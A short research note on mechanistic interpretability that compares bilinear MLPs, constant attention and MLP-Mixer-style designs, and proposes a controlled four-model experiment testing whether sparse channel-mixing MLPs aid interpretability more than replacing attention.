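Bilinear MLPs are closer to linear than standard MLPs, so their weights could be analyzed exactly. Constant attention gave a similar benefit in modular addition. Neither result shows that people can name more of a model's features.

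MLP-Mixer has fewer kinds of parts than a Transformer, and ResMLP also makes token mixing linear. But neither design makes the channel-mixing MLPs sparse, and these MLPs hold nearly all the weights. Limiting how many of their neurons can be active would probably help interpretability more than replacing attention does.

Researchers could test this with four small models, one for each pairing of attention or fixed mixing with dense or sparse MLPs. They could compare the models first at equal parameter count and then at equal loss. The task should include some sentences that require recall and some that don't, because otherwise the models with fixed mixing could look easier to interpret only because they failed to learn recall.
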